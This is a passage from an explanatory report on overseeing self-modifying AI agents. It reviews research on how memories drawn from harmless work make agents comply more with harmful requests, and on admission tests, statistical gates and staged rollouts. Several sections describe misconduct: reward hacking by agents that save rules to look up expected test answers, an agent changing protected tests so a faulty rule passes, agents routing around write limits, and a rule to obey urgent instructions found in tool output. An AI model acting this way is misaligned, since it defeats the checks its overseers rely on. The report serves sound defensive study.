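Suppose an agent looks after a company's database. In March, it proposes emptying the temporary folder and trying again whenever a job fails because the disk is full. The owner knows the folder contains only leftovers, and approves. In June, the agent proposes saving a backup in the temporary folder before each upgrade, because the upgrade program looks for it there. The owner approves that too. In July, an upgrade fills the disk and fails halfway. The agent empties the folder, which deletes the backup, and tries again. The second attempt ruins the database.

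Each rule is safe without the other. Someone reading both together might notice the conflict, but the owner read them three months apart. Checking every pair of entries for conflicts takes 105 comparisons in a memory of 15 entries and 19,900 in a memory of 200.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) explains that two skills can each be safe alone but unsafe together, because the combination allows sequences of actions that neither skill allows alone. In an example from *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), one skill reads files and another uses the network, so an agent with both can send private files to a stranger. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), attacks of this kind almost never worked on single skills but succeeded more than 33% of the time on combinations. The researchers chose combinations that could be dangerous, so the figure doesn't show how often two approved skills conflict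 by accident.

A person who reads the whole memory might find such a conflict. Harm that comes from the memory as a whole, rather than from a particular pair of entries, is harder to find.

### Ordinary experience and harmful requests

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience from harmless work makes agents more willing to do harm. In one experiment, the agents' memory came from 812 ordinary tasks on realistic shopping, forum and software sites. The software condensed this experience into reusable workflows and then froze the memory, and the models' weights never changed.

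The agents then received 100 harmful requests from BrowserART, a safety test for agents that use a web browser. GPT-4o carried out 37% of them without the memory and 50% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 17% to 23%. A difference of six requests could be due to chance, but the rate rose for all seven models on all three sets of harmful requests, including one for household robots.

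In a second experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the agents added lessons to memory as they worked. Longer prompts can also change a model's behaviour, so the researchers ran a control in which they removed the memories and lengthened the standing instructions by the same amount. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the agents carried out.

| Model and test | Without memories | With memories | Longer instructions, no memories |
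|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, browser | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, browser | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o, household | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, household | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |

Length therefore explains little of the rise. But the agents did behave less safely when the software gave them more than the usual three memories at each step, even though every memory came from a harmless task.

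Zhao and colleagues think the cause is that an agent learns from stored successes how to act but not when to refuse. In one household test, an agent's prompt contained three entries that would be hard to object to: find and activate key components, locate objects and put them where they belong, and break a task into smaller steps. When asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent cited all three and planned to do it.

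Three paid annotators examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, they attributed 50% of cases to general procedures, 45% to steps that are dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting something, and 5% to memories that had mainly fixed the format of the agent's answer. Format fixes accounted for 39% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household test. In those cases, the agent had previously failed to carry out the request because it couldn't write a usable plan, so part of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence.

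Stored refusals had the opposite effect. When the researchers added experience from 50 harmful tasks that the agent had refused, it carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer ordinary tasks, a problem known as over-refusal. An owner who approves notes about successes and rejects notes about refusals as useless could therefore make the agent less safe, while one who approves every note about a refusal could make it less useful.

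### Skills written by experts

An owner might try to avoid the problem by using better entries. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared skills that software extracted from agents' successful work with skills that experts wrote for legitimate tasks. They tested five models on three benchmarks and counted how often an agent given a harmful request took at least one unsafe action.

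The extracted skills raised success on ordinary tasks by 10.3 percentage points on average, and unsafe behaviour by the same amount. The expert skills raised success by 8.7 points and unsafe behaviour by 12.7. Agents acted unsafely on 53.4% of harmful requests when given skills that matched the request, compared with 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length.

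The researchers also let the agents improve their skills over 100 steps, keeping revisions based on how well they worked on ordinary tasks. Success rose by another 9.6 points and unsafe behaviour by another 4.9. A reviewer who approves each revision because it makes the agent better at its job applies much the same standard.

These experiments measure what happens when someone makes a harmful request, which matters more for an agent that serves the public than for one that takes instructions only from its owner.

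### When success teaches the wrong lesson

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger fall in refusals. A coding agent worked through a set of real software problems for three rounds and condensed its experience into strategies. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4% before. It produced working malicious code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter. This result comes from one agent and one model.

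Memory can also worsen an agent's response to ordinary requests. Shao and colleagues describe a customer service agent whose records link refunds with high ratings, so it starts offering refunds to customers who haven't asked for one. They wrote 40 such test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings. In one, reassurance had been rated highly, and a medical agent advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose the action with the best record even though it went against the interests of the user or the company. They never did so without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories to contain a misleading pattern, the result doesn't show how often such patterns arise in real work.

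In a separate simulation, the service agent built its own history over 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This shows that a memory can pass several checks and then change abruptly, though a single simulation with ten queries per check can't show how common such jumps are.

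### Do newer models have the same problem?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the misleading histories on 11 newer models. Ten did worse with the histories. In customer service, all ten made the unsafe choice in at least 90% of cases, and GPT-5.2 went from 0% without the histories to 100% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four fields. The same model carried out more harmful requests in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so resisting one effect of memory evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Several researchers worked on both the original test and the replication, so the replication isn't fully independent.

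Telling an agent to treat memories as references rather than rules helped only partly. In the original study, it raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Among the newer models, it eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe choices in sales, but the model's rate of unsafe choices in service stayed at 100%.

Liu and colleagues also found a case where self-modification didn't reduce safety. They let agents use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours and rewrite their own core instruction files. They then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested each with 30 attacks hidden in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often on all four models, and the largest drop in success rate was from 53% to 33%. Many popular posts on the network were about security, and the agents seem to have learned caution from them. This fits the view that the effect of a growing memory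 depends on what it contains.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how a growing memory changes the effect of a bad entry already in it. Each agent had a note describing a workflow that could expose passwords, along with up to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of unrelated records from routine software work. The note stayed the same, but agents exposed passwords more often as the harmless records accumulated. This happened in all seven combinations of model and software, including ones with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A reviewer checking any one of those records would have had no reason to reject it.

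### What a reviewer might still catch

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues had people review the updates, so their results don't show how often reviewers would catch harmful ones. They do show that entries can do harm without looking harmful, but reviewers might still catch some of these. A manager who knows the refund policy might well reject a note that links refunds with high ratings. A reviewer could also reject vague advice, such as breaking tasks into steps, because it adds nothing.

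The expert-written skills are the closest evidence on human-vetted entries, and they also increased unsafe behaviour. But the experts wrote procedures for legitimate work, and nobody asked them to predict how an agent would use those procedures after a harmful request.

Even a reviewer who knows about the danger can't easily act on it one entry at a time. Suppose that 200 entries contributed equally to GPT-4o's rise from 37% to 50%. Each would have added 0.065 percentage points. A rule of thumb gives the number of test requests needed for each version of a memory to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

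n ≈ 16 × q(1 − q) / δ²

Here q is the average share of harmful requests that the agent carries out, and δ is the difference in that share between the versions. Detecting the whole rise takes about 230 requests per version, while detecting one entry's share of it would take about nine million. In reality, entries contribute unequally, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with growing memories, much of the rise came early. Still, testing the whole memory can reveal harm that is too small to detect in any single update.

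### Comparing the whole memory with a fixed start

The remedy is to test and review the whole memory at regular intervals. The owner keeps a fixed set of requests and a starting version of the memory, which could be empty or one the owner has read in full and tested. The requests should include ordinary tasks, harmful requests the agent should refuse, and temptations such as an unjustified demand for a refund. The agent answers every request with the starting memory and again with the current one, and the software prevents it from saving anything during the test.

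Al-Tawaha and colleagues used this method and showed why the requests must stay the same. They ran an email agent on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, an energy company, in the period leading up to the company's collapse. Violations accumulated over time, even for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and sensitive. An owner who only counted violations would have mistaken the effect of the changing emails for an effect of the agent's memory.

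Each test should also compare the agent with the same starting version. If an owner tests every month and accepts a rise in unsafe behaviour of up to two points since the previous month, the agent could become 24 points worse in a year without failing a test. If the owner changes the underlying model, they need to retest the starting memory with the new model.

A person who reads only the latest diff can miss gradual change in the same way. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite of the agent's memory says the user likes spicy food, and a later one says the user loves very spicy food. Each edit is small, but the last version is wrong. They propose keeping a permanent log of the original observations and regularly correcting the memory against it. If each rewrite adds an error of at most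 ε, the total after T rewrites can reach Tε. Correcting the memory every N rewrites keeps the total below about Nε, plus any error the correction leaves behind. With a correction every 20 rewrites, the limit after 240 rewrites falls from 240ε to about 20ε plus that leftover error. This result is theoretical and assumes the corrections work, and Lam and colleagues haven't tested the design.

An owner can realistically read the agent's whole memory only if it is small. Hermes Agent's two memory files together hold roughly 600 words, which an owner can read in a few minutes. A large store of skills would take far longer, so the owner might read only the entries the agent uses most and rely on tests for the rest.

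If the current memory does worse than the starting one, the owner has to find out why. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes software that neutralises one memory entry, runs the agent again and compares its actions and results. This can identify a bad refund rule, but it works less well when many entries each contribute a little to the problem. The owner may then have to remove a whole group of entries or restore an earlier version.

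Even with regular tests, an agent that changes abruptly the day after one can do harm until the next. Checking its actions reduces that harm. Zhang, Shen and colleagues gave one model an automated guard that checked each proposed action before the agent could carry it out. Without the guard, skills raised the model's unsafe behaviour by 15.4, 7.9 and 12.4 points on the three benchmarks. With the guard, they raised it by 5.3, 0 and 3.1 points. The guard also blocked some legitimate work, cutting success on ordinary tasks by an average of 5.8 points when the agent had skills.

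### Limiting growth and removing old entries

An owner can also limit how much memory influences the agent. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests of office assistants, those whose memory favoured recent messages had a fairly steady violation rate, usually 10% to 20%, however long the history grew. Assistants whose memory searched the whole history reached 30% to 50% in simulated offices. The researchers had chosen requests that were likely to cause trouble, so ordinary rates would be lower. In one typical failure, an assistant put one patient's details in a reply to another, which is less likely if it can't retrieve the old records.

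These results support limiting how many entries an agent retrieves for a task, as well as how many it stores. But a limit alone won't make the agent safe, because even three memories at a time raised the rate of harmful actions in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

Expiry dates suit facts that go out of date, such as the port number of a staging server. The agent could confirm the number at its next successful login, and the software could remove the note if the agent hadn't confirmed it for three months. Using an entry without confirming it shouldn't extend its life. The formula that Lam and colleagues recommend measures an entry's age from the last time the agent retrieved it, so a wrong rule that the agent consults every day would never expire.

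An expiry process can also delete warnings that the agent rarely needs. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that if software keeps memories according to how much they help with tasks, it will gradually discard those that matter for safety. A rule against deleting the only backup might go unused for a year and then prevent a disaster. Such rules belong in a protected file that neither the agent nor the expiry process can change.

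## Can automated tests replace the reviewer?

A person who reads an update has to guess how it will change the agent's work. An automated admission test measures the change before the agent may keep the update, by having the agent attempt the same tasks with and without it. Because software doesn't tire, the test is as thorough for the fortieth update of the day as for the first. It can still let harmful updates through if it leaves out the tasks that those updates make worse, if there are too few runs to distinguish harm from chance, or if the results are judged badly.

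### How an admission test works

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to reschedule a meeting, and the assistant creates a second calendar event instead of moving the first. It then proposes a rule to edit the existing event whenever a request mentions "reschedule". The software adds the rule to a temporary copy of the agent's memory and tries it on three sets of tasks:

- target tasks like the one that prompted the rule, such as moving other meetings, where the rule should help
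- near misses, where the request looks similar but the rule should not apply, such as adding a second event, cancelling one or changing only a reminder
- protected tasks, which the agent already does well and the rule must not spoil

The software compares each result with the result from the unchanged memory. It keeps the rule if results improve on the target tasks and get little or no worse on the other two sets. If the decline is limited to one recognisable kind of request, the software narrows the rule and tests it again. Otherwise it rejects the rule.

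In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this calendar rule this way. The rule raised the score on target tasks by 10.4 points but failed on 3 of 16 near misses. The software then limited the rule to requests to change the time of an event when exactly one event matches. This reduced the gain to 7.6 points but eliminated the failures, and the agent kept the rule.

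### Falsification-gated self-evolution

Tang and colleagues call their method falsification-gated self-evolution, because it looks for cases that prove an update wrong. The agent must write each update in four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect, and which program will check that result. For a flight booking, the program might check that the database contains both an outbound and a return flight.

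By default, the software uses 8 target tasks, 16 near misses and 16 protected tasks. It admits an update only if

- the average score on target tasks rises by at least 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1
- no more than 5% of near misses go wrong, through either a lower score or a missing expected result
- the average loss on protected tasks is at most 0.01, with gains counted as zero

One failure in 16 is already 6.25%, so an update has to pass all 16 near misses. But a rule that fails on one near miss in ten would still have about an 18% chance (0.9^16) of passing them all.

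In one run, the software accepted 104 of 380 candidate updates. Another 101 improved the target tasks enough but failed the other checks, with errors on an average of 23% of near misses. A test that only measured whether an update fixed the original problem would have accepted those too. One rejected rule had the agent follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It helped on several target tasks but failed on 5 of 16 near misses, and no narrower condition cleanly separated the cases where it helped from those where it failed.

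Tang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. They counted an admitted update as harmful if it lowered results on tasks the test had not used.

| Version of the method | Harmful share of admitted updates | Web tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.6% | 39.8% |
| No protected tasks | 8.1% | 38.2% |
| A language model judges the results | 9.4% | 36.7% |
| No near misses | 10.6% | 37.4% |
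| Updates in free text instead of four parts | 11.3% | 35.6% |

Adding near misses to the other checks cut the harmful share by about two thirds. With eight tests per update, near misses chosen for each update exposed roughly twice as many bad updates as tests picked at random.

An owner may see a harmful share above or below 3.6%, depending on the task. In a breakdown by benchmark, the share ranged from 1.9% in school mathematics to 13.1% in a test of memory for long conversations, and it exceeded 3.6% in 10 of 14 cases. Tang and colleagues link the low rates in mathematics and coding to cleaner automatic checks.

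The default test needs up to 80 runs per update because the agent attempts each of 40 tasks twice. The hypothetical agent that proposes 40 updates a day would need up to 3,200 runs a day.

### The Self-Healing Harness

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested new rules while agents worked through a stream of tasks. A harness is the software around a model. Their harness detects when work stalls or gets worse and notifies the agent, which can then write a rule to prevent the problem.

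With the new rule in place, the software replays up to three failed sessions and up to two protected sessions. The rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session. The software rejects the rule if any measured score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

Replays led to 420 acceptances and 383 rejections. In 211 of the rejections, or 55%, the rule had improved the failure that prompted it but worsened a protected session. More than a quarter of the rules decided by replay therefore seemed to fix one problem but cause another. A reviewer who saw only the original failure and the proposed rule would have had good reason to approve it.

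However, Tayebati and colleagues warn that agents vary from run to run, so with at most five replays a change near the 0.05 margin may be due to chance. They did not check whether repeating the replays would give the same verdicts.

The way the Harness picks sessions makes chance more of a problem. The Harness compares each replay with the original score instead of running the agent again without the rule. The agent was unlucky in some of the failed sessions and lucky in some of the protected ones, so scores in both groups would tend to move back toward the average even if the rule did nothing.

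Suppose, to simplify, that each session either passes or fails, that the new rule has no effect, and that the agent passes half of its attempts at the failed tasks and nine tenths of its attempts at the protected ones. At least one of the three failures would pass on replay 87.5% of the time, and both protected sessions would pass again 81% of the time. The software would accept the useless rule in 71% of cases. In another 17%, it would reject the rule for appearing to fix one problem while causing another. Some of the 211 conflicts may therefore be noise. The Harness could also have missed real conflicts, since it replayed no more than two protected sessions per round.

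Agents with the Harness had higher average task scores than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. In the largest comparison, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that accepted every proposed rule immediately, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from testing the rules. The Harness also raised total spending to 1.72 times the baseline and made runs roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

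On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the software couldn't replay old sessions, so it instead checked whether the original problem became rarer over the next three sessions, without any protected tasks. It rejected no rules in those four runs. An automated gate can thus become as much of a formality as a board that approves every change.

The tests also missed a gradual decline. In one comparison, the Harness went from 0.017 points ahead to 0.016 behind as its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every rule had passed its own test. The Harness also retested the full set on stored sessions, but that check covered only drops of at least 0.05 in individual cases and did not detect a small loss spread over many tasks.

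### How many runs a small effect requires

Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks, and an update lowers that to 77%, a fall about as large as the one Anthropic found after its April 2026 prompt change. The rule of thumb for comparing two versions of a memory is a rounded form of this formula, which gives the number of runs needed with the update, and again without it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

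where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 again sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77, the formula gives about 2,940 runs per arm, or 5,880 in total. Testing 40 updates a day this way would take about 235,000 runs.

With 40 runs per arm, the test could reliably detect a fall from 80% only if the rate dropped to about 52% or lower. Small admission tests can therefore stop updates that badly damage performance on the tested tasks, but they can't rule out small, general harm.

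Comparing results task by task makes better use of the runs. Tasks where both versions succeed or both fail don't help show which version is better. The comparison depends only on wins, where the update turns failure into success, and losses, where it does the reverse. If wins and losses together make up 10% of tasks, running about 870 tasks once with each version is enough to detect the same three-point fall.

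*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an edit to a skill document wins more often than chance would explain. An edit with five wins and three losses raises the average score, but it fails the test because a fair coin would do at least as well 36% of the time. An edit with eight wins and no losses passes because chance would produce that result once in 256 attempts. Under the usual rule of keeping any edit that raises the average, edits broke as many as 42.8% of the test items that the agent had previously solved. The stricter test reduced this breakage in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and gave the best final score in all 20.

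Reusing one test set also makes it easier for useless updates to pass. If an agent tries a hundred of them on the same 40 tasks, some will score higher by luck. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on the same data and reports only the successes. In runs where there was no real improvement to find, agents that kept every update that raised the score accepted 13 to 21 useless changes per run.

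PACE's remedy works like a series of bets. The software starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 after each win, halves it after each loss, and accepts the update if the stake reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, but one loss raises the number needed to ten. The software can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which saved about 18% of test runs in one experiment. The chance of accepting each useless update is at most 5%, so an agent that proposes 40 useless updates a day could still get two accepted. ZayxShawn tested the method only on small models and edits to a single prompt.

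*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a method for controlling errors across a series of updates. When agents kept every update that raised the test score, an average of 45.6% of the accepted updates brought no real improvement. The method reduced this to 2.8%. Its formal guarantee is much looser, ensuring only that, at the settings used, no more than 30% of accepted updates, on average, will lower the score by ten points or more.

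Cautious tests reject many useful updates. One of the older statistical gates that Gao and colleagues tried accepted no updates. Their own method accepted only 11% to 21% of the updates that would have helped, while the simple rule accepted 38% to 60%. Agents using their method still improved slightly more, by an average of 24.8 points compared with 23.6, because they didn't lose their early gains to bad updates.

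### Checking a memory when the agent uses it

An agent doesn't need thousands of runs to check a fact it can look up. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* describes this approach in GitHub's coding assistant. When Copilot stores a fact about a project, it also stores citations to the lines of code that support it.

In GitHub's example, Copilot finds that a version number appears in three files and must be the same in each, and it saves that fact with the three locations. Before relying on the fact in a later session, Copilot reads those lines in the current branch, the version of the code it is working on. If the lines are gone or contradict the fact, its instructions encourage it to save a correction. If they still support the fact and it is useful, Copilot saves it again with a new date.

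According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, though successfully checking and using an entry may restart that period. Project owners can read and delete the stored facts. Copilot Memory has been on by default for individual subscribers since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). People still have some role in the process. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a permission prompt that tells the user whether a new memory will be private or visible to everyone on the project.

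GitHub tested the system with deliberately false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every test case, but doesn't say how many cases there were. These false memories were fairly easy to expose. A harder test would use real citations that support only part of the claim. For example, a note that all the company's servers use port 2222 could correctly cite the staging server's configuration file, which shows the port for only that server.

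In a randomised comparison, developers merged 90% of the code changes Copilot proposed with memory and 83% of those it proposed without memory. This is good evidence that the memory system as a whole is useful. It doesn't show how much the checking contributes, because GitHub did not compare checked memories with unchecked ones. Merging is also a form of human approval, so the percentages measure what developers accepted, not whether the code was correct.

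Checking a fact at the time of use has an advantage over an admission test when the fact can change. A note about port 2222 could pass every test in March and be wrong by June. An agent that reads the configuration file before each login will notice the change, and the check takes only a few reads.

Behavioural rules are different because usually no line of code makes them right or wrong. An agent can check whether three files contain the same version number, but it can't look up whether "always return a concrete answer" will improve its work. Copilot has a similar difficulty with personal preferences, and according to GitHub, it uses its "best judgment" to decide whether they still apply.

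### The cases nobody thought to test

Tests cover only situations that have already happened or that somebody thought of. The rule to empty a full temporary folder would pass every test in which the folder held no backup. A test of task success would also miss an update that stores a password in memory, though a human reviewer might spot it at once.

More tests help only if they resemble the agent's real work. Tang and colleagues calculate how far a guarantee based on near misses carries over to other tasks. If the real near misses differ from the test ones by a share ρ of their probability, the failure rate may be higher by up to ρ. Nobody knows ρ for future tasks, but if it were 0.10, an update guaranteed to fail at most 5% of the time could fail 15% of the time.

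The owner can reduce this gap by writing a new test for every failure that occurs in use. This is a good use of the owner's time because each test applies to every later update, while reading an update protects against that update alone. A test written after the first failure would come too late to save a backup lost to an emptied folder, so the owner still needs to monitor updates after release.

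Some work also has no reliable automatic check. A program can confirm that a calendar event moved, but it can't easily check whether a letter to a grieving customer struck the right tone. Tang and colleagues exclude tasks without a stable check from their test, so an update that harms those tasks could still pass. A human reviewer can at least consider them. None of these studies had people judge the same updates as the software, so they didn't measure which catches more bad updates.

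### Agents that learn to pass the test

An agent may also find an update that raises its score without improving its work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding agent could save a rule to look up the answers the tests expect and return those. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of such behaviour, points out that a single edit can pass the tests by exploiting them while violating what the user wanted.

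Selecting agents by score doesn't always make them cheat more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) follows a series of agents that repeatedly rewrote their own software, with versions selected by a numerical score. On 38 cases from a type of task not used in the selection, the original agent cheated 55% of the time, a later one 39% and the latest 32%. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and an agent that cheats on a third of its tasks is still hard to trust. The researchers couldn't identify which rewrites caused the improvement.

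The best protection is to keep some tests hidden from the agent and replace them regularly. The proof behind Tang and colleagues' method depends on this. If the software uses some near misses to narrow a rule, it needs new ones for the final decision, because the narrowed rule may fit only the examples used to narrow it.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Many tests use a language model to judge whether the agent did well. Like the Notary in Gullstrand Heander and colleagues' experiment, this judge may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the update. In Tang and colleagues' study, using a model as the judge more than doubled the share of admitted updates that were harmful.

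A model used as a judge can also make its own mistakes. During development, the models that scored the Harness's work penalised agents for using its harmless read-only tools. Tayebati and colleagues found this mistake in about 14% of the scoring explanations they sampled. Clearer instructions reduced it to 0.17%, but someone had to read the explanations to find the mistake first.

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested what happens when a model can overrule another's decision. The task was to choose the one of seven policies that first protected one group and then produced the best overall result. When the reviewing model could replace any proposal, it replaced 85 of 96 correct ones with worse choices. This happened with both models tested, which were fairly small.

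Ali then let the reviewer overrule a proposal only if the reviewer gave evidence that the proposal broke the protection rule and that the replacement did not. A program checked the evidence against the task data. All 96 correct proposals survived, and the reviewers repaired as many violations as before. But the program also blocked useful corrections to proposals that obeyed the rule but were not the best choice. In a second set of tasks, this reduced the share of such proposals that ended up optimal. The drop was 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other.

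For memory updates, this supports using a model to flag potential problems and, wherever possible, a program to check the outcome. A model might rate a booking rule as sensible, but a program can check the database to see whether the flights were booked. When a program can't check the outcome, the owner could compare a sample of the model's ratings with their own.

### Why the agent must not edit the tests

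This protection disappears if the agent can change the tests, and it wouldn't have to be malicious to do so. Suppose a new rule makes a customer service agent grant refunds too freely, and a protected task fails as a result. An agent trying to get its work accepted might conclude that the task is out of date and change the expected answer. The rule would then pass, and so would every later rule with the same fault.

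Tayebati and colleagues put the scoring software, the acceptance rule, the stored sessions and the record of decisions where the agent's tools can't reach them. The agent can read its own workspace and write a rule, but it can't decide whether the rule stays. The researchers assume that the agent doesn't try to get around these limits, and the Harness doesn't protect against an agent that finds another place to store instructions. An owner also has to restrict where the agent can write, because an update saved outside the official memory would never be tested.

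The tests can't stay the same forever, though. If an administrator moves the staging server back to port 22, a test that expects 2222 will reject the correct update. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which the evaluators change along with the agents. A new evaluator may replace the old one only after being checked against correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator. An owner could do something similar by keeping a set of old updates, some known to be good and some known to be bad, and trying each revised test on them before using it on new ones.

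## Do staged rollout and rollback protect better than prior approval?

Some harmful updates will get past both a reviewer and an admission test, because neither can examine work that the agent hasn't done yet. Staged rollout and rollback limit the damage from those updates after release by lowering the exposure, E, in the formula for expected harm.

### How to stage an update

Suppose a company's support agent handles 10,000 requests a day and proposes a rule to close any request after two days without a reply from the customer. The rule would clear out old requests, but it might also close some that customers still care about. The company could stage it as follows:

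1. The software saves the current memory as a numbered version and makes a copy that includes the new rule.
2. It picks 5% of customers at random and handles their requests with the copy. All other customers form the control group.
3. It compares the share of requests resolved in the two groups.
4. If the difference stays within limits that the company set beforehand, the software gives the rule to 25% of customers and then to everyone. If not, it returns the first group to the saved version.

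Engineers call the first group a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. This protects users but makes the fault hard to see in the overall figures, so the software has to count errors separately for each version. Google also warns against switching everyone at once and comparing results before and after, because results on a busy Monday may differ from those on the weekend for reasons unrelated to the release.

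Self-modifying agents complicate staged rollout because they keep learning during the trial. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes that an agent must not change itself while it is the canary, since operators would then be watching a different version from the one that passed the earlier tests. Shared memory causes another problem, because the new rule can affect both groups if a canary agent saves a note that the control agents read. The company should therefore keep the canary's notes in a separate store until the trial ends.

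Lonkar also recommends giving someone explicit authority to stop the trial. The log should identify both versions and record when the trial ran, how much work used the update, what the measurements were and why any rollback happened.

How long a trial takes depends on how much work the agent does. Suppose the agent resolves 80% of requests and the new rule lowers that to 77%. With 19 control requests for each canary request, by the usual formula the trial needs about 1,600 canary requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The support agent would handle that many in a little over three days, but an agent with 200 tasks a day would need more than five months. That second agent could detect a fall from 80% to 50% within three days, since that takes only about 23 canary tasks.

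Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because the effects of simultaneous trials can mix. An agent that proposes 40 updates and completes 200 tasks a day has only five tasks per update, too few for its owner to stage each update separately. Releasing updates in batches would give each trial more tasks, but would make it harder to find the update that caused a problem.

A personal agent may have no second group for comparison. *MOSS* (2026), which describes agents that rewrite their own source code, explains that canary releases don't suit a single agent tied to one user's sessions and memory. Its software replaces the whole agent and can return to the last version known to work. It keeps the record of that version separate from the update request, so an outdated request can't trap the agent in a loop of rollbacks. A memory entry is only text, so the owner could instead have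 the software include it in randomly chosen sessions and compare those with the rest.

### What large operators have measured

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system of the same name that monitors releases in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Safe deployment had traditionally relied on emails, approval by several parties and experience-based judgement. Gandalf collects crashes, failed requests and performance data, estimates which of many simultaneous releases caused a fault, and stops that release. One part of the system analyses the hour before and after each deployment and produces a decision in about five minutes. A slower part analyses up to 30 days of data in about three hours.

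During eight months of use, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in releases to the machines that run customers' programs. For these releases, 92.4% of its alarms were correct, and no bad release caused a high-impact outage. It blocked 99.2% of suspicious releases before they reached production, and the time to deploy a change everywhere fell by more than half. Azure reviews and tests changes before rolling them out, so many of these failures had presumably got past earlier checks.

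The results for the services that manage customers' machines are less clear. In more than 1,200 regional deployments, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, of which 37 were correct, and missed two real problems. By those counts, it caught 37 of the 39 real problems, or about 95%. Li and colleagues report 99.8%, which seems to be the share of all deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing.

In one case, Gandalf correctly stopped a release because of failures in another component. The team that made the change said the failures were unrelated to it, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the release again at the next stage, and the team then investigated and found that its change had caused the failures.

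Li and colleagues didn't have people judge the same releases, so the study doesn't measure how much better Gandalf is than human approval. Azure also has advantages that most agent owners lack. Gandalf analyses more than 20 terabytes of data a day, and crashed machines are much easier to count than slightly worse answers.

LinkedIn applies similar methods to an agent whose instructions change through automated search. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) describes a cycle, usually weekly, in which new prompts and search settings must pass regression checks, which look for lost abilities, and then a staged rollout. The software can return to the previous version if a measurement crosses its limit. LinkedIn tries new ways of working in low-traffic services first. When a search index became polluted and would have taken hours to rebuild, engineers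 restored service in minutes by redirecting queries to content they knew was safe.

In a two-week randomised trial, the share of product and technical questions resolved without a person rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, and none of the monitored measures, such as customer satisfaction and moderation incidents, got worse. The new system also had better prompts and a different search method, so the trial doesn't show how much staging contributed. LinkedIn has avoided part of the problem with memory, because nothing carries over between its agent's sessions except through versions that have passed an evaluation.

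The navigation company Waze estimates that staged rollout prevents a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Google Cloud. This is Waze's own estimate, and Google owns Waze and sells cloud services.

### An update that reached every machine at once

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs on its customers' computers. It released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, before general release. But it also sent out small configuration files that described suspicious behaviour to look for, and it didn't stage those.

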